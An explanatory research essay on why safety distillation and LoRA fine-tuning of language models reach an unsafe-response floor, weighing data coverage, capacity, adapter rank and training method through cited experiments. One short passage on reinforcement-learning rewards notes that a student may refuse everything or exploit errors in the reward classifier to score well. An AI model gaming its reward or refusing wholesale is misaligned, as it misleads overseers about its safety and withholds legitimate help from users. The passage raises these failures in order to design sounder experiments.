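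Training runs also differ by chance. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained models to label prompts as safe or unsafe, then tested them on prompts from new sources. Between runs that differed only in random seed, the share of harmless prompts wrongly flagged had a standard deviation of 8.8 to 19.6 percentage points. Even at 8.8, a developer comparing two kinds of run would need about 25 of each for a difference of 5 points to equal two standard errors. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that safety after fine-tuning also varies widely with the model, the adapter settings, the data and the evaluation method.

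### Why a floor does not prove a representational limit

The measured unsafe rate can stay at 8% for several reasons, however many similar demonstrations the developer adds. The teacher may sometimes be unsafe itself, or the classifier that scores the responses may flag safe ones. The test may include situations that the demonstrations leave out. Training may stall before it reaches a good policy, or the model family may contain no safer policy. An easy first step is to run the teacher through the same test with the same classifier. If the teacher scores 3%, that leaves 5 of the 8 points to explain.

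Hara and Hino distinguish a faulty teacher from a small student by how well the student copies. Making that check on both training prompts and new ones narrows the cause further:

| Copies the teacher on training prompts | Copies the teacher on new prompts | Likely source of the unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Well | Well | The teacher |
| Well | Badly | Too few demonstrations, or too narrow a range |
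| Badly | Badly | The student's capacity or the training method |

A student that copies its teacher poorly on the training prompts may still have the capacity to copy it well. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues trained an image classifier to copy a teacher with the same architecture, so the teacher's own weights were a perfect solution. The student agreed with the teacher on 79% of the training images after 300 passes through them, and on 83% after 5,000. When they instead started the student's weights a quarter of the way from random values to the teacher's, training still ended in a poor solution, but from three-eighths of the way the student reached nearly 100% agreement.

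This weakens Cho and Hariharan's argument that capacity is the limit, which rested on how badly students matched the largest teachers. It may matter less for language models, because fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model rather than random weights.

### Changing the demonstrations

The table continues the hypothetical example. Each row repeats the whole curve after one change.

| Change | 1,000 prompts | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | Fitted floor |
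|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 14% | 11% | 9.5% | 8% |
| More varied situations | 23% | 13% | 8% | 5.5% | 3% |
| Larger student that learns faster | 14% | 11% | 9.5% | 8.8% | 8% |
| Larger student with a lower floor | 15% | 9% | 6% | 4.5% | 3% |
| On-policy training | 12% | 7.5% | 5.3% | 4.1% | 3% |

Comparing training runs at a single dataset size can mislead. At 1,000 prompts, training on varied situations looks harmful, and the larger student that only learns faster looks better than the one with the lower error floor.

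Adding demonstrations of the same kind also lengthens training, because with the same number of passes, twice the data means twice the steps. The student, the teacher, the loss and the mix of situations stay fixed. One experiment in Fireworks AI's *three tests to run before you switch from LoRa to FullFT*, an article from a company that sells fine-tuning, avoids this problem by keeping the number of steps at 6,000. A model with 9 billion weights had to arrange components on a line without breaking any constraint. Training an adapter on ten times as many distinct examples roughly doubled its share of valid answers. The adapter had already solved every training puzzle that the company sampled, so it needed more varied examples.

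The developer can test for missing situations by replacing some demonstrations with ones from new kinds of situation, keeping the total the same. If the floor on the unsafe rate falls from 8% to 3%, the original student could already represent a policy that is unsafe only 3% of the time, and the narrow demonstrations explain the 5-point difference. But the new situations may simply resemble those in the test, as Anthropic's look-alike scenarios did. To guard against this, the developer can keep some kinds of situation out of every training set and test on those.

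In another Fireworks AI experiment, models learned to trace short programs whose data always sat in a fixed range of positions. They became unreliable on longer programs that used new positions. Varying the positions in training raised accuracy on the longer programs by 34 points with full fine-tuning, but by only 4 with an adapter. How much a change in the data helps can therefore depend on which weights the developer trains.

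### Using a larger student

A test with a larger student should keep the same demonstrations, teacher and loss, and use a model from the same series. Other differences will remain, because larger models usually know more after pretraining and may need a different learning rate. They can also need longer training on the same data. In Dang and colleagues' experiments, larger students benefited from unfamiliar solutions only after several passes.

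A single score can also hide how model size affects different kinds of error. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) trained students of several sizes on teachers' summaries of court opinions. Students of every size left out less than before, but factual errors rose in the smallest student (0.6 billion weights) and fell only in larger ones. The size at which errors began to fall instead of rise was between 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights with one teacher and between 1.7 and 4 billion with another. A fixed limit on what a student can express would not move when only the teacher changes, although one teacher's summaries may take more capacity to imitate.

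Changing one thing at a time can also miss a cause. Suppose the student still fails on requests in coded language during tool use, because it is too small to decode them and the demonstrations never include them. Using a larger student alone would not reduce these failures, and neither would adding the missing demonstrations alone. Only a run with both changes would show that both limits bind.

### Changing to on-policy training

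Switching from SFT to on-policy distillation means the student writes the training text, but it usually also changes the loss and the learning rate. Piskorz and colleagues found that those two changes matter more than who writes the text. A fair test of the text's source keeps the prompts, the teacher, the trainable weights, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate the same. For example, a developer can use the teacher's full next-token probabilities and forward KL in both runs, and change only whether the teacher or the student writes the text.

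If the floor falls from 8% to 3%, the family again contained a safer policy, but not necessarily the teacher's. In the wireless example at the start, on-policy distillation produced a far safer policy than SFT did, although neither matched the teacher. A large coverage coefficient can have a similar effect, because SFT then needs many more demonstrations to find the student's best policy.

The developer should also check whether SFT has removed an ability or only pushed the student into another model's style. If a little training on the student's own earlier responses restores the ability, it was still in the weights.

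### Optimising the safety standard directly

A developer can test the policy family most directly by training the same weights without the teacher, using reinforcement learning with a reward for safe responses, and then measuring how often the student is unsafe on new prompts. If the rate is 3%, the best policy in the family is unsafe at most 3% of the time, so the family did not impose the 8% floor.

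The reward has to penalise wrongful refusals, or the student can score perfectly by refusing everything. The student may also exploit mistakes in the classifier that gives the reward, so a different classifier or a person should judge the final responses.

Failure is much less informative, because reinforcement learning may never try the policy needed. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* shows this with random two-digit codes that appeared in the training answers but not in the questions. After SFT, an adapter stored 92% of the information in the codes. When trained with reinforcement learning instead, the same adapter stored none of it, because the model hardly ever guessed a code correctly. Starting reinforcement learning from the student that SFT has already made fairly safe reduces this problem.

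*Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a check that needs no training and measures how often a student can finish a teacher's correct solution after seeing part of it. A safety version should show only the teacher's reasoning about the request, since an opening such as "I apologize" would by itself almost guarantee a refusal.

### How large an adapter needs to be

Raising an adapter's rank is a cleaner test of capacity than changing the student, because the model and its earlier training stay the same. In full, the LoRA formula is

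$$W' = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA,$$

where $W_0$ is $d \times k$ and $\alpha$ is a constant that scales the update. Training changes the $r(d + k)$ numbers in $B$ and $A$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 8, that is $8 \times 8{,}192 = 65{,}536$ trainable weights, against 16.8 million in the full matrix.

In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab trained adapters with ranks from 1 to 512 to see what happens when a dataset holds more information than an adapter can store. Low-rank adapters kept pace with full fine-tuning at first and then learned more slowly, but their loss did not stop at a distinct floor. A flat floor of 8% is therefore not the usual sign of an adapter with too little storage.

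The article also gives a rough way to estimate when an adapter runs out of storage. An adapter holds about 2 bits per trainable weight, and memorising a typical dataset takes about 1 bit per token. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million weights, so it can store about 6 million tokens. A thousand safety demonstrations of 1,000 tokens each would fill a sixth of that capacity. Baseten (2025), a company that runs AI models for other firms, found that adapters of ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind on 30,000 clinical examples with about 1,000 output tokens each, while rank 8 kept up. Those examples contain about 30 million output tokens. For a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate would also put the limit between ranks 4 and 8, which have room for 24 million and 48 million tokens.

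The position of the trainable weights matters as well as their number. Thinking Machines Lab found that adapters on the attention layers alone did worse than adapters of equal size on the MLP layers, which process each token separately. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* reports a more extreme case, in which an adapter on a model with random weights stored only 0.71 bits per weight because the frozen output layer could not give any token a probability above about 2%. Training one more number, a multiplier on the output scores, raised storage to 3.23 bits per weight, which shows that the adapter had capacity it could not use.

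A poorly tuned learning rate can also look like a representational limit. Thinking Machines Lab found that adapters need a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning. In Fireworks AI's program-tracing experiment, full fine-tuning beat an adapter by 31 points, but the lead disappeared once the company tuned the learning rates. On a different task, raising the adapter's rank from 32 to 128 improved validity by 8 points, but the company had not yet ruled out the data or the learning rate as the cause. A developer should retune the learning rate at every rank before concluding that rank made the difference.

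### Adapters with thirteen weights

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, made adapters far smaller than rank 1 allows. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each matrix to

$$W' = W_0 + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^\top,$$

where $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the largest components of $W_0$ and the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Only the numbers $v_i$ change, and many matrices can share them. The table shows the scores of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school mathematics.

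| Trainable weights | Reinforcement learning | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen weights can express a policy that scores 91%, so limited representation does not explain why SFT stopped at 83%. SFT still worked best with a million weights or more. So even if enlarging an adapter improves SFT, the smaller adapter may have been able to express a good policy. Morris and colleagues suggest that SFT uses capacity to learn details of the demonstrations that are irrelevant to the right answer. Part of the gain over the untrained model's 76% may come from learning the expected answer format, since the same untrained model scores 88.2% in another evaluation they cite.

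Very small families also need fewer demonstrations for a guarantee, which is one reason to study them, as *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) does. Thirteen 16-bit weights have $2^{208}$ settings, so by Foster and colleagues' bound, about 29,000 demonstrations would reduce the squared distance from the teacher to 0.01, compared with 2.2 billion for a million weights. However, the bound applies only if the family contains the teacher's policy, which will rarely be true of a family this small.

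### Safety training with adapters

A rank-1 adapter can be enough to teach a model simple refusals. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights on harmful requests paired with refusals. Rank-1 adapters made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and preserved much more of their reasoning. Yet in the largest model, the full fine-tuning update had an effective rank of 40 to 100 in most layers. The rank of a full update is therefore not a measure of the rank the behaviour needs.

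Their theory, which covers linear regression, shows when too low a rank does produce a true floor. If $\Theta$ is the change that the safety task requires, its effective number of directions is $k_\Theta = \|\Theta\|_F^2 / \|\Theta\|_2^2$, and the loss on the safety task satisfies

$$L \ge C\left(1 - \frac{r}{k_\Theta}\right)$$

whenever $r$ is below $k_\Theta$. Here $C$ is the average squared size of the correct outputs. If the change spreads evenly over four directions, a rank-1 adapter keeps a loss of at least 75% of $C$, even with unlimited demonstrations. An adapter with too few directions thus has a floor, whereas the adapters with too little storage in Thinking Machines Lab's experiments only slowed down.

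The safety tests included openly harmful requests but not jailbreaks, so they do not show that rank 1 is enough for an agent with tools. Adapters also did not balance safety and usefulness well on an instruction-following model with 1.5 billion weights. Xue and Mirzasoleiman think this is because instruction following occupies fewer directions than reasoning, which makes it easier to damage, but they did not measure those directions.

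### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Zhang and colleagues compared an improved copy of the student with a larger, unfamiliar teacher, so size and familiarity changed together. Separating their effects requires two more teachers. One should have the student's architecture and size but a different training history, so that its policy is unfamiliar but the student can still represent it. The other should be larger, with responses that match the student's style. All four teachers should be equally safe, respond to the same prompts and write responses of similar length. The student should train all its weights, which guarantees that it can represent every teacher of its own size.

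| Teacher | If capacity is the limit | If the demonstrations are the limit | If the training method is the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved copy of the student | Student matches it | Student matches it | Student matches it |
| Same size, different history | Student matches it | Student falls short until the demonstrations are more numerous or suit it better | Student stays short until the loss, learning rate or starting weights change |
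| Larger, matched for style | Student stays short | Student does as well as with the copy | Student does as well as with the copy |
| Larger, in its own style | Student stays short | Student falls short | Student falls short |

Capacity and the other explanations predict different results only for the two added teachers. For the teacher of the same size as the student, the researchers could add a run that starts the student at the teacher's weights. If that student stays safe but students from ordinary runs with plentiful demonstrations end up unsafe, a safe solution exists and ordinary training is failing to reach it. The researchers should also check, as Stanton and colleagues did, how closely the student resembles a teacher it never learned from, because two good models agree on many prompts even when neither imitates the other.

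Suitable models exist, such as the two in *Distillation as Probability Transport* (2026) that have 1.5 billion weights each and were post-trained separately. The paper checks that teacher and student split text into the same tokens and format conversations the same way before comparing their token probabilities.

Matching the larger teacher's style to the improved copy's is the hardest part. The teacher could write many responses to each prompt, and the researchers could keep only those about as likely under the student as the improved copy's responses. But a response can be unlikely because its style is unfamiliar or because the student cannot represent the policy behind it, and this filter would remove both kinds of response. The experiment should therefore include tasks where the safe decision is difficult, such as tracing permissions through many steps, so that they remain difficult after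 the wording is matched.

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a mathematics experiment close to part of this design. Reinforcement learning had improved a student with 1.5 billion weights, and on-policy distillation from the student's earlier version removed the whole improvement. Distillation from a teacher in the same series with 7 billion weights lowered the student to almost the same level, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than the student. The two teachers differed greatly in size but had similar training, and the student could represent the smaller one exactly. Training history evidently mattered more than size in this case.

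In another comparison, two teachers with 4 billion weights each had similar scores, but the student learned better from the one whose likely next tokens overlapped more with its own. Researchers could use that overlap to check how well a teacher's style matches the student's.

With four teachers, four dataset sizes and five random seeds, the full experiment would take 80 training runs. Fireworks AI prices one adapter run on its 9-billion-weight model, with 63 million training tokens, at $92. At that rate the 80 runs would cost about $7,300, not counting teacher preparation, the extra training for full fine-tuning or any additional seeds.
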